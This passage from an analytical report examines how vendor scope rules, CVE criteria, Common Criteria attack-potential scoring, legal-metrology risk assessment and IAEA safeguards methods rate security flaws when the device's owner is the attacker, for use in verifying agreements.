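The chipmakers have a reasonable case. They designed these products mainly against software attackers, and data centres have locks and guards to keep out people who might tamper with the hardware. The Hacker News relayed advice to run servers in physically secure places and to choose cloud providers with independent physical security. For an ordinary cloud customer, the likely attackers are other customers, criminals who break in over the network, and perhaps a dishonest administrator. The cloud company itself has a strong reason not to steal customers' data, because it would lose a lot of business if they caught it.

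Stronger protection also has drawbacks. Intel's mode for detecting alterations uses memory that would otherwise help correct errors, which makes the server less reliable. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that early versions encrypted at most 256 megabytes, which was small enough to allow a much stronger form of encryption than large servers use.

Critics reply that customers buy TEEs because they don't trust whoever has the machine. Schneier acknowledged that the attacks need physical access, but called this "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), Moore, a security specialist, was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". Goodin found that Intel, AMD and Nvidia all promoted TEEs for servers in remote locations, where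 physical access is a leading threat. More than a dozen other organisations gave assurances about TEEs that Goodin considered confusing, misleading or false.

The exclusion is harder to defend because the TEE.fail equipment cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. That is hard to reconcile with the consortium's goal of making attacks by owners uneconomic, at least where the data or the false attestation is worth more than the equipment. Still, AMD could point to a published document that excluded physical attacks. Customers who wanted more than AMD promised had chosen the wrong product, although the promotional material would have made that an easy mistake.

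In a verification system, the inspected party usually controls the server room, so its locks and guards are no more use to the verifier than the Russian fences that Johnston and Maerli rejected. The verifier can't switch to a more trustworthy host, because it is checking whether this particular host follows the rules. A TEE that depends on physical security could still be useful if the verifier supplied that security, for example with its own seals and cameras, but the assurance would then depend partly on them.

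Some blockchain networks that run on many participants' computers have already faced this problem. *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, a Polkadot forum discussion, quotes the WireTap researchers as naming Secret Network, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE among the projects whose security they had broken. Such networks use attestation to check that a participant's computer is running the agreed code in a protected area. A participant with an extracted key could pass that check while reading data meant to stay hidden. Proposals to verify AI agreements through attestation would rely on a similar check.

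Organisations can add their own protections. Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp's use of SEV-SNP included measures that would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers. This helps against outsiders, but users who want to check on Meta itself need to know whether the measures also constrain Meta.

### Other rules that exclude the owner

Microsoft publishes the criteria it uses to decide which Windows flaws get a security update. A flaw must violate the goal of a security boundary or security feature, and it must be severe enough. If it doesn't meet both criteria, Microsoft by default only considers fixing it in a later version. A very damaging attack can therefore go without a security update because it doesn't violate one of those goals.

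Microsoft does not treat the line between a computer's administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system, as a security boundary, because administrators control a device's security and can turn off its protections. In its guide to rating bugs, Microsoft writes that administrator scenarios "do not have security concerns by definition". This makes sense if Windows is protecting the administrator, but it doesn't suit a game company that suspects the player.

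Microsoft applies the same reasoning to Shielded Virtual Machines, a feature it built to help protect a virtual machine's secrets from malicious administrators of the servers it runs on. The feature depends on those administrators being unable to compromise the kernel, which Microsoft doesn't promise, so by default Microsoft doesn't issue security updates for ways to bypass the feature.

Microsoft makes some exceptions. It intends to fix flaws that let outside code read or alter the contents of its software enclaves. In May 2026 it also added a category to its criteria that includes protection for cryptographic keys. The stated goal is that even an attacker with administrator rights can't export a protected key in readable form. A vendor can thus treat the administrator as an attacker for one narrow promise without doing so for the whole machine.

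The rules for CVE numbers leave more room for argument. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, advise against treating a physical attack as a vulnerability unless a "specific security feature, supported claim, or policy" defends the product against it. For example, a product might be designed to start only with known good components. The exception seems to cover the motherboard flaw that Riot Games found, which needed physical access but defeated a protection against plug-in devices. The program's revision history shows no change to this rule since May 2024, so it also applied when TEE.fail appeared.

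Whether TEE.fail qualifies depends on what counts as a supported claim, and either answer is defensible. AMD's published threat model excludes physical attacks, which suggests that it made no such claim. However, the program's definition of a vulnerability includes violations of an "implicit security policy", and a critic could argue that promotions for remote servers imply one. The rules also advise organisations to assign a number when they can't reach a clear decision, but they advise against treating physical access to memory or a processor as a vulnerability in itself.

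The organisation whose remit best fits the product, often the vendor, gets the first opportunity to assign a number. If it declines to number a publicly disclosed flaw, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the program must make its own decision. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can dispute it, so Intel's refusal didn't have to be final.

Two other CVE rules affect verifiers. The first is that a way around "inherently imperfect detection" should not get a CVE number unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Anti-cheat software and fraud detection both miss some violations, so a new way to evade them may never qualify. The second is that flaws in products that were never publicly available should not get numbers, which would exclude much equipment built specially for inspections.

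Bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting flaws, can be stricter still. GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* excludes, for all its services, flaws that require local access to a system. GitHub also sells a version of its software that customers run on their own servers, and it disguises the code to discourage modification. It knows that people can undo the disguise, read the code and perhaps get round licence restrictions, but it pays nothing for reports of this. GitHub is the verifier here, because it is checking whether customers keep to their licences, and it has decided to accept the weakness.

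### Low severity and no rating

AMD (2026) gave a score of 4.6, or medium, to CVE-2025-48517, a flaw that lets a malicious hypervisor cause a partial loss of confidentiality. In the score's vector, AMD recorded that the attacker needs high privileges and that the loss occurs in a subsequent system, with no damage to the vulnerable system. A verifier might object that a server's operator already has those privileges. Because the vector shows AMD's privilege rating, the verifier can replace it with its own.

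TEE.fail has no official vector to correct. An organisation that chooses what to fix by score would never find the attack on its list, and EPSS wouldn't cover it either. Even a CVE number doesn't guarantee a severity score, since the CVE Program doesn't require its records to include one.

A vendor that calls an attack out of scope doesn't promise to stop it and may never fix the flaw. The attack may still be easy, common or harmful. The vendor may also accept the research, as Intel and AMD both thanked the TEE.fail researchers for reporting their attack. If a vendor has no scope statement, the verifier knows even less, because perhaps nobody has examined the product.

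## Which published schemes already score the owner as the attacker?

Intel and AMD did not score most physical attacks on their processors, but laboratories that test security products have rated such attacks for years. They follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products. A manufacturer states what its product protects and against which attackers, a laboratory tries to break it, and a certification body decides whether to issue a certificate. The laboratories' manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), includes a method for calculating attack potential, a points score for the effort an attack takes.

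### Five kinds of effort

The evaluator judges five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Published points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; then 3 more for each extra month up to the fourth (13) and 2 more for each of the next two (17); 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
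| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

A proficient attacker knows how that type of product behaves, while an expert also understands its algorithms and hardware and knows how to devise new attacks. Restricted information is what a manufacturer shares under a confidentiality agreement, and critical information is what only a few individuals know. Bespoke equipment may be specially made, very expensive or subject to controls on its sale. An expert may need less time, and better equipment may make up for less skill, so evaluators use the least demanding combination of factors that works.

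In the manual's example, someone guesses another user's PIN at a terminal that limits attempts. The attacker can try 60 numbers an hour. There are 5,026 permitted four-digit PINs, so an average attack takes about 42 hours. A layman could do this with ordinary equipment and no inside knowledge, and the attack's total score is 1.

A higher total means a harder attack, so a low total is bad for the product, which is the reverse of a CVSS score. The manual groups the totals into five bands, and the band determines which of five resistance levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, a product can claim.

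| Total for a successful attack | Attacker needed | Highest level the product can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | 5 |

If a manufacturer claims level 5 and the laboratory finds a successful attack worth 21 points, the product fails under Common Criteria rules. Level 5 requires resistance to attackers in the "high" band, and a score of 21 falls in that band.

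The total does not measure how much damage the attack does. An attack counts if it defeats any of the manufacturer's stated security requirements. Attack potential therefore serves the same purpose as CVSS's exploitability metrics and leaves the judgement of harm to whoever wrote the requirements.

Attack potential treats owners differently from CVSS. A flaw gets a lower CVSS score if the attacker must touch the device, even if the attacker owns it. Under attack potential, an owner with unlimited access adds nothing to the total for window of opportunity, so the product isn't rated as harder to attack because of the access required. Evaluators can rule out an attack if guards would catch the attacker before it was finished. The manual's example is an attack that needs two undisturbed weeks in a building with regular patrols. Evaluators can't use this argument if the product's physical surroundings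 are unknown. In an inspection, the surroundings may be known, but the argument still fails because the guards work for the attacker.

Evaluators take the assumed attackers and the intended environment from the manufacturer's own statement, so a manufacturer can get a certificate without listing the owner as an attacker. A verifier would have to read that statement before relying on the certificate.

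### Finding an attack and repeating it

Smart cards, the chips in bank cards, passports and phone SIMs, stay in the hands of people who might want to break them. European certification bodies have a separate version of the method for these devices, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), usually called the JIL document. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adapted it for EU certificates. The points below come from ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a February 2025 draft that ENISA published before the European Commission adopted the new version.

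The method assumes that attackers buy or otherwise obtain the cards and can study them for as long as they like. It replaces window of opportunity with the number of cards the attack uses up, since some attacks destroy several cards before they succeed. It also scores each attack twice, once for finding the attack and showing that it works ("identification") and once for repeating it on another card ("exploitation").

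| Factor | Points for finding the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0–6 | 0–10 |
| Expertise | 0–7 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0–9 | 0–5 |
| Number of cards needed | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Equipment | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Special test samples | 0–9 | Not applicable |

ENISA explains that organisations using certified cards need to know how hard an attack is to demonstrate and how hard it is to repeat "once a script is published on the Internet". Evaluators assume that a different person repeats the attack, using full written instructions from the first attacker. The first attacker may have spent weeks working out exactly when and where to disturb the chip, but the second can look this up and so may need less time and skill.

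In the extreme case, the first attacker extracts a master key that every card shares, and repeating the attack takes no further work. Evaluators then generally give no points for exploitation, because the instructions for the attack can include the key. A verifier that put one secret key in all its devices would face the same problem, however well each device protected the key.

The points for repeating an attack weight obstacles differently from the points for finding it. A day's work earns 1 point when finding the attack and 3 when repeating it, and using up more than 100 cards earns 3 points when finding it and 6 when repeating it. This seems right, because a slow, wasteful procedure matters more to someone who wants to forge thousands of cards than to a researcher who had to make it work once.

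ENISA acknowledges that assuming full sharing is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. The assumption might be less pessimistic for an inspectorate, because one government could repeat an attack at all its own sites without sharing the method with anybody.

Evaluators add the two scores together for the final rating. A total of 31 or more counts as high resistance, 25 to 30 as moderate, 21 to 24 as enhanced-basic and 16 to 20 as basic, while anything lower gets no rating. An attack that is very hard to find but easy to repeat can have the same total as one that is fairly hard at both stages. The difference would matter a great deal to the verifier once somebody had found the attack, but the verifier would need the two subtotals to see it.

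These band names are one step lower than the general manual's for the same result. ENISA names a band after the strongest attackers the product resists, while the manual names it after the attackers who can break the product. A product that only a "high" attacker can break is therefore "moderate" in ENISA's bands and "high" in the manual's.

An attack can be worthless if it takes too long. ENISA gives the example of a card whose keys stop working within days of its reported loss, which makes an attack that takes a week to extract them impractical. But if the card holds keys for the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Disabling a lost card's keys depends on someone reporting the loss, which a cheating owner won't do.

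The special test samples in the table are cards with some protections switched off, or with secrets that the evaluator already knows. They save the laboratory time. A real attacker might steal one or get one with an insider's help, so the points for a sample depend on how closely the manufacturer guards it. The evaluator calculates the total with and without the samples, and normally keeps the lower one.

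Some practitioners doubt that the smart-card approach suits networked devices. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, describes the spread of an attack to many devices as "catastrophic" and treats remote attacks as being of much greater interest than physical ones. According to the slides, the existing method also hardly considers attacks with several parts. Favoring remote attacks makes sense for a maker of connected products, but it would bring back the assumption that makes CVSS a poor fit for inspection.

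### What an EU certificate requires

The EU adopted its Common Criteria certification scheme, the EUCC, in 2024. The scheme uses the five AVA_VAN levels, which the European Commission ties to the assurance levels a certificate can offer. In December 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* listed version 2 of the smart-card document among those that apply at AVA_VAN levels 4 and 5. Version 2 covers certifications that began on or after 29 December, while those already under way can keep using the earlier version. Larger equipment such as payment terminals has its own attack-potential document.

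Both groups include parts of the digital tachograph, the device that records how long a lorry driver has been driving. Drivers and haulage companies can gain from a false record, and they have the device with them all day. In this case, the EU scheme already certifies part of a verification system.

A certificate shows the verifier that a product passed at a stated level, but it doesn't list flaws with their scores. The European Commission requires ENISA to publish the manufacturer's security statement for each certificate. But ENISA's smart-card document only outlines the attacks, and refers readers to the certification bodies for detailed descriptions and example ratings. This secrecy is understandable because a detailed rating could help someone repeat the attack, but it makes the ratings hard for outsiders to check.

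The EU may also replace the Cybersecurity Act, the law under which it adopted the EUCC. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) accompanied a January 2026 proposal to do so.

### Traders who own the scales

Legal metrology is the regulation of measurements that affect trade, such as those made by petrol pumps, taximeters and gas meters. The instrument often belongs to the seller, who could profit from a slightly false reading. *Software Risk Assessment for Measuring Instruments in Legal Metrology* (Esche and Thiel, 2015) puts the number of regulated instruments in Germany at 130 million, used in transactions worth about €157 billion a year. Esche and Thiel both worked at the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national metrology institute.

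European authorities cooperate on these rules through WELMEC, which publishes guides for manufacturers and for the bodies that approve instruments. *The new European software guide for legal metrology* (Richter, Grottker and colleagues, 2006) describes how WELMEC's software guide based its requirements partly on an instrument's configuration and partly on its risk class. The classes ran from A to F, and a higher class required manufacturers to protect the software more strictly and examiners to check it more closely. Because a risk class is assigned to a type of instrument before anyone has found a flaw in it, it can't be used to rank two flaws in the same petrol pump.

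WELMEC has since moved towards assessing particular threats. Its *Guide 7.1 Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026) is part of a revised set of guides, with changes that WELMEC calls fundamental. Anyone who has problems with the new guides can use the 2025 software guide for another 18 months. WELMEC's guides are "purely advisory" (*Guide 7.2*, 2023), but EU law has required manufacturers since 2014 to include a risk assessment in their documentation.

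In Esche and Thiel's method for such an assessment, the evaluator first uses the legal requirements to list everything that needs protection, such as the measurement software, the stored readings and the log of past interventions. The evaluator then describes each threat as an attacker harming one of these assets, and studies the manufacturer's documents for ways to carry it out.

In the simplest version, Esche and Thiel treat manufacturers, distributors, users, repairers and customers as untrustworthy and equally motivated to cheat. They trust only the market surveillance authority. If any of the untrusted parties has a password, the modelled attacker has it too. This avoids having to estimate how dishonest a particular trader is and, unlike CVSS, doesn't treat the need for administrator rights as an obstacle.

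Each threat gets an impact score from 1 to 5. The usual score is 5, because the method treats all the legal requirements as equally important. The evaluator chooses a lower one only if the attack affects a single measurement or if the authorities could detect it later. The evaluator then adds up the Common Criteria points for the attack and converts the total into a probability score:

- 0–9 points: 5
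- 10–13 points: 4
- 14–19 points: 3
- 20–24 points: 2
- more than 24 points: 1

The last step is to divide the impact score by 5 and multiply by the probability score. This gives a risk score, and here a higher number is worse.

### A grain dealer's moisture meter

One published example concerns a meter that measures moisture in grain. Wetter grain fetches a lower price, so a dealer who buys from farmers could gain from a meter that reads too high. The threat is that someone replaces the meter's approved software. Esche and Thiel assume that the attacker is the meter's operator, the only person with adequate access.

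| Factor | Esche and Thiel's judgement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than 180 days | 19 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **28** |

The paper's text gives the total as 29, but its table gives the correct sum, 28. Both totals give a probability score of 1. The impact score is 5, so the risk is 5 ÷ 5 × 1 = 1, the lowest possible.

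Most of the 28 points come from Esche and Thiel's judgement that the attacker would need more than half a year to write software that behaved like the approved version without making customers suspicious. That seems reasonable for the first dealer who tries, but a second dealer with the same model could perhaps buy a copy of the software, and would then need neither the half-year nor the expertise. Under the smart-card method, the evaluator would score that second attack separately. Esche and Thiel followed the general Common Criteria method, which has only one score, so their result doesn't show how quickly the protection might weaken once the software was for sale.

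Their use of difficulty as a measure of probability is also debatable. A hard attack is less likely than an easy one if the attackers and rewards are the same, but they rarely are. Because every trader is assumed to be equally motivated, the number really measures how feasible the attack is. A verifier that wanted to rate severity separately from intentions might prefer that.

### Would two evaluators agree?

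The points are based on estimates. Common Criteria guidance describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for different technologies and environments. Evaluators may choose numbers between those in the table, and may depart from the calculated rating where, for example, an attack relies on an unlikely coincidence. The guidance also warns that several flaws, each hard to use alone, may together justify a lower rating.

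Esche and Thiel expected fairly consistent results. They argued that the points rise logarithmically, so two evaluators with slightly different time estimates would choose similar scores. The published table only partly supports this. Between one and four months, the points rise linearly, by three for each extra month. If one evaluator thinks an attack takes two months and another thinks four, their totals differ by six. No band between 10 and 24 points is wide enough to contain both totals, so anywhere in this range the disagreement would change the rating.

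In 2015, a WELMEC subgroup was trying out the method, and Esche and Thiel planned to have different evaluators assess the same generic instruments, which is the right way to test whether the results can be reproduced. Esche, Salwiczek and Grasso Toro later worked on expressing the results more formally in *Formalization of Software Risk Assessment Results in Legal Metrology*. This should at least make it easier to see where two assessments differ.

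The smart-card industry relies more on shared practice. Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* describes a group of chip makers, card vendors, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers that aims to make evaluations comparable. ENISA's document reflects this experience. It defines levels of expertise at length and lists ratings for about thirty tools. The evaluator must justify the points in writing, the manufacturer can challenge them, and the certification body decides if the two can't agree.

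This procedure probably reduces disagreement. It also gives the manufacturer, which benefits from a higher total, a say, but not the people who will rely on the card. They have to trust the certification body to represent their interests. Legal metrology has a similar weakness. WELMEC's *Guide 7.2* (2026) defines the assessor as someone the instrument's manufacturer has chosen, though Esche and Thiel would count the manufacturer among the possible attackers. The usual defence is that a separate body still has to approve many of these instruments and can reject a poor assessment.

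### Points that age

The equipment an attack needs may be rare today but common in a few years. ENISA classifies equipment mainly by purchase price: up to €10,000 is standard, €10,000 to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. A tool whose price falls can therefore move into a lower category and reduce the total score of every attack that uses it. High-end graphics cards are already on the standard list.

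ENISA expects this and says the equipment tables will need regular updates as computers become more powerful and tools become cheaper or easier to get. It also counts the work of inventing a new technique towards the total only until a date that the certification body sets, however difficult that work was.

The general manual changes more slowly. Its 2022 edition has the same maximum for each factor that Esche and Thiel took from the 2012 edition. The meaning of the categories can arguably change without a new edition, since "standard" equipment is whatever attackers can readily get at the time. The manual also allows for freely distributed tools that can let people with little expertise carry out an attack. But an evaluator has to notice these changes, and a certificate issued earlier is still based on the old judgement.

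EU rules also allow certification bodies to reassess a product that hasn't changed if the threats around it have. They can then confirm the certificate, extend it, or withdraw it and perhaps issue one with a different scope. Esche and Thiel likewise suggested repeating an assessment after some time, because attackers' resources and motives change. Smart cards are often difficult or impossible to update, according to GlobalPlatform's slides, so a lower rating may leave the verifier with little to do except replace the cards already in the field.

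### What the cheater stands to gain

Neither the general method nor the smart-card version scores the attacker's motivation. The general manual gives motivation three meanings: how likely an attack is, how much the target is worth, and how much skill and money an attacker is prepared to use. It concludes that motivation is hard to turn into a probability except at the extremes, and that the value of a target is subjective.

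Evaluators can defend this approach by arguing that the attacker's motivation is considered earlier. A manufacturer that expects determined attackers should aim for a higher AVA_VAN level, and whoever writes the standard requirements for a type of product can include motivation explicitly. This works if the person choosing the level bears the loss when the protection fails, but less well if the manufacturer chooses and someone else is cheated.

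In Esche and Thiel's method, the attacker's gain has almost no effect on the score. Impact means a breach of the legal requirements, whether or not anyone loses money. A false reading that costs each customer a few cents could therefore score the same as one that costs a farmer much of a harvest's value. They had a legal reason for this, because the directive sets the same essential requirements however much money is involved. They also let evaluators remove a threat if the attacker would have no motive to carry it out, but this adjustment is crude because any threat that remains still counts in full.

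The 2015 paper proposed, as future work, making motivation a separate part of the score, and warned that the Common Criteria points would then need careful changes. Esche and Thiel took up the problem in *Incorporating a Measure for Attacker Motivation into Software Risk Assessment* (2016).

### A trader's budget and a state's

These schemes were developed with criminals, dishonest customers and traders in mind, and their points stop rising at a level of effort that a government may easily manage. Any attack that takes longer than six months gets 19 points for time, whether it takes seven months or seven years. The maximum total is 57, but every total from 25 upwards falls into the same band, "beyond high". That band covers more than half the scale, and a state's attacks on a well-made device would probably fall within it.

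Prices raise the same difficulty. A machine costing over €200,000 would put off most grain dealers, who could never recover the money from slightly cheaper grain, but a state that runs nuclear laboratories may already own several. The points for inside knowledge may not help an inspectorate either, if the host insisted on examining the device before allowing it in.

Evaluators may not report the attacks that matter most here. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from FMV, Sweden's certification body, explains that laboratories typically don't recognise flaws that need a very powerful attacker as potential flaws. They have to report only those remaining flaws that an attacker one band higher could use. This rule is efficient for a company buying office equipment, but a verifier facing a state would learn little from a short list of remaining flaws on a level 2 certificate, because the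 list would leave out the harder attacks.

A shortage of devices to experiment on may be one obstacle that an attacker can't easily overcome with money. The smart-card method treats an attack as impractical if it uses up too many devices relative to the number made. If a manufacturer produces 20,000, the limits are 1,025 devices for finding an attack and 248 for repeating it. A state trying to experiment on an inspectorate's equipment might have trouble getting even a few spare copies, unless it could buy them or build its own.

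More generally, users of the method can also reply that nobody has to describe the attacker with a band. Under Common Criteria rules, whoever writes the security requirements can instead specify the attacker's expertise, equipment and other resources one by one. An inspectorate could state that its attacker has experts in every relevant field, bespoke equipment and unlimited access, and ask the laboratory to test against that attacker. The laboratory would still have to find the attacks with its own staff and budget. According to ENISA, an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a smart card, and has to estimate how much further someone with more time could get.

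## How do arms-control inspectors decide how much a missed violation matters?

Nuclear inspectors start with the harm a missed violation could do, whereas attack-potential schemes rate how hard an attack is and leave the harm to whoever writes the security requirements. The IAEA works out how much material a state could hide, how close that material is to a weapon, and how long the state would have before anyone noticed. Together, these factors show how much depends on a camera or seal, though none of them is a severity score for a faulty one.

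### How much material, and how soon

In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. The figures allow for losses during processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

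Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA assumes that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested the process and has finished all the non-nuclear parts. Conversion time doesn't include the time needed to move the material to the plant or assemble the weapon.

A timeliness goal sets how quickly inspectors should be able to detect a diversion, meaning the removal of material from peaceful use. The goals below come from the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), and the other figures come from the glossary.

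| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Either of these in compounds such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

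A camera that fails for six weeks is therefore a much bigger problem in a plutonium store than in a store of natural uranium. CVSS would give the camera's flaw the same base score in both places.

The one-month goal doesn't guarantee a warning before a state has made weapon parts. Turning metal into parts takes 7 to 10 days, so a well-prepared state could finish them before inspectors were due back. Transport and assembly would take some extra time, though, and few states would meet all the IAEA's assumptions.

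The quantities are also disputed. In 1995, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that they were much too high because a competent designer could build a weapon with less material. If so, inspectors could meet their targets and still miss enough for one.

### The chance of catching it

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container in a large store, so they measure a random sample. The detection probability is the chance that they identify a diversion of a given size if one has occurred. To identify it, they must pick at least one container with material missing and recognise from the measurement that something is wrong.

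The IAEA publishes the formula it uses to decide how many containers to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here n is the number of containers to check, N is the number in the store, and β is the IAEA's accepted chance of missing the diversion. D is the smallest number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain the quantity of concern, usually one significant quantity.

If inspectors check n of the N containers, each emptied container has about a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all D emptied containers are left out is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

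Take an imaginary store with 100 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. A state would need to empty four cans to obtain 8 kg, so D is 4. The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, which it calls low, medium and high. For the high level, β is 0.1:

n = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 43.8, so inspectors check 44 cans.

The formula assumes that the instrument always recognises an empty can. If a flaw makes it miss half of the empty cans it measures, the chance of detection falls as shown in the table, which uses exact probabilities for the same store.

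| Target | Cans checked | Detection with a perfect instrument | Detection if the instrument misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (90%) | 44 | 91% | 63% |
| Medium (50%) | 16 | 51% | 29% |
| Low (20%) | 6 | 22% | 12% |

To get back to 90% with the faulty instrument, inspectors would have to check 88 cans, twice as many as before. An inspectorate can weigh those extra checks against the cost of a repair. The plan is also sensitive to the significant quantity. If the IAEA halved the figure for plutonium to 4 kg, as critics like Cochran and Paine might want, D would fall to 2 and inspectors would need to check 69 cans even with a perfect instrument.

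Checking more cans doesn't help with every flaw. The IAEA distinguishes a gross defect, where all or most of the material is missing from a container, from a partial defect, where some of it remains, and a bias defect, where only a little is missing. Suppose the state takes half the plutonium from each of eight cans. If the instrument can detect a half-empty can, checking 44 cans gives a 99% chance of detection, because there are now eight to find. If it can detect only an empty one, the chance is zero even if inspectors measure every can. The two instruments would perform equally well in a test that used only full and empty cans.

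The calculation also depends on the state not knowing which cans the inspectors will choose. If the sampling list leaked, the detection probability could fall to zero even if nobody tampered with the instrument.

### Errors in the accounts

At plants that process nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas, the amount in the accounts rarely matches the amount that staff find when they take stock, because measurements are imperfect. The difference, which can be a shortfall or a surplus, is called material unaccounted for. Inspectors have to decide whether it is larger than measurement error can explain.

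A false alarm is an apparent loss when nobody has diverted anything. The IAEA generally keeps the probability of one at about 1% to limit the number of differences it has to investigate. The lower it sets this probability, the larger a real loss must be to trigger an alarm.

Suppose a plant's measurements have a standard deviation of 2 kg, and inspectors investigate only when the missing amount exceeds three standard deviations, or 6 kg. They would have an 84% chance of noticing the loss of 8 kg of plutonium. If a flaw in the plant's scales doubled the standard deviation to 4 kg, the threshold would rise to 12 kg and the chance would fall to 16%. Inspectors could lower the threshold again, but they would then question or even accuse honest operators more often.

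The size of the plant matters too. A constant 1% error is trivial in a laboratory that handles 10 kg of plutonium a year. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg, it amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Repeating the measurements doesn't remove a constant error, because it affects every measurement in the same way.

### Routes to a weapon

The calculations so far cover a single site, but a state that wants a weapon usually has to complete several steps, often in different places, and inspectors may have a chance to notice each one. In its acquisition path analysis, the IAEA therefore lists the technically plausible ways a state could obtain one significant quantity of material suitable for a weapon.

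The IAEA gives the example of a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. One possible route has four steps:

1. Divert declared uranium from the conversion plant.
2. Make it into targets for the reactor at a secret site.
3. Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium.
4. Separate the plutonium at a secret site.

The IAEA sets a technical objective for each step, such as detecting misuse of the reactor, and where possible identifies more than one way to meet it. Inspectors can check the accounts and measure material at the conversion plant. For secret sites, they depend more on published information and on visits the state may not have agreed to. An additional protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, can greatly improve their ability to investigate such sites.

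The IAEA then ranks the objectives. It considers what the state is technically able to do, how close the material is to being usable in a weapon, how well inspectors can meet the objective, and how many routes the objective covers. The last factor favours checks at points that several routes share. If five routes pass through one reactor, a reliable check there helps block all five, so a flaw in it weakens the defence against all five.

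The IAEA doesn't publish a ranking of equipment flaws by route, but its method supports a rough comparison. If inspectors had an independent 50% chance of detecting each of the four steps above, the state would have about a 6% chance of completing the route unnoticed. A flaw that blinded inspectors to the first step would raise that chance to about 13%. A state that already holds highly enriched uranium metal in a declared store could make it into weapon parts within days, and a check on the store might be the only one with time to work. In that case, a flaw that disabled the check would raise the state's chance of going unnoticed from 50% to 100%.

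Checks are seldom independent, since the same government may control every site. It could, for example, move material between plants so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at the same time to prevent this. A second check therefore makes a flaw less severe only if the state can't defeat both checks in the same way.

Acquisition path analysis leaves out whether a state intends to follow a given path. This is close to the distinction between severity and risk, and it means the IAEA doesn't have to declare which governments it distrusts.

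### Should the same flaw count equally everywhere?

From the late 1980s, the IAEA based its work at declared sites on its Safeguards Criteria, which specified what inspectors should do at each type of facility. Under these criteria, the IAEA assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. Under the newer state-level concept, it considers each country's nuclear activities and abilities as a whole and writes a separate plan for that country. It may therefore give similar reactors in two countries different amounts of attention, and the same camera fault could matter more in one country than in the other.

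Some governments, with Russia among the most vocal, objected when the IAEA reported on the idea in 2013. Critics feared that the IAEA would gain new powers without states' consent, and that plans made for individual countries would let in political judgements. They were also uneasy about information from third parties, which could include other governments' intelligence services.

The IAEA held six technical meetings with its members and replied in August 2014. It said that the approach created no new rights or obligations, and that it would use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. It gave an exhaustive list of six factors it could consider, including a state's nuclear industry, the quality of its accounting system and how well it cooperates with inspectors. It also said that most information would still come from states and inspections, and that staff would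 check information from any other source. The old criteria would remain the main basis for work at declared sites in countries where the IAEA had not yet concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

The reply deals fairly well with the complaint about new powers, because the agreements still limit what inspectors may do. It is less convincing on equal treatment. Applying the same procedure to every country doesn't lead to the same number of inspections, and "the nature and scope of cooperation" takes more judgement to assess than a quantity of plutonium. The plans are also internal IAEA documents, so outsiders can't check how the agency ranked one country's routes against another's. But identical inspections would waste effort in countries that lack the means to complete a route, and leave less for countries that do have the means.

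### "Adequate" or "effective"?

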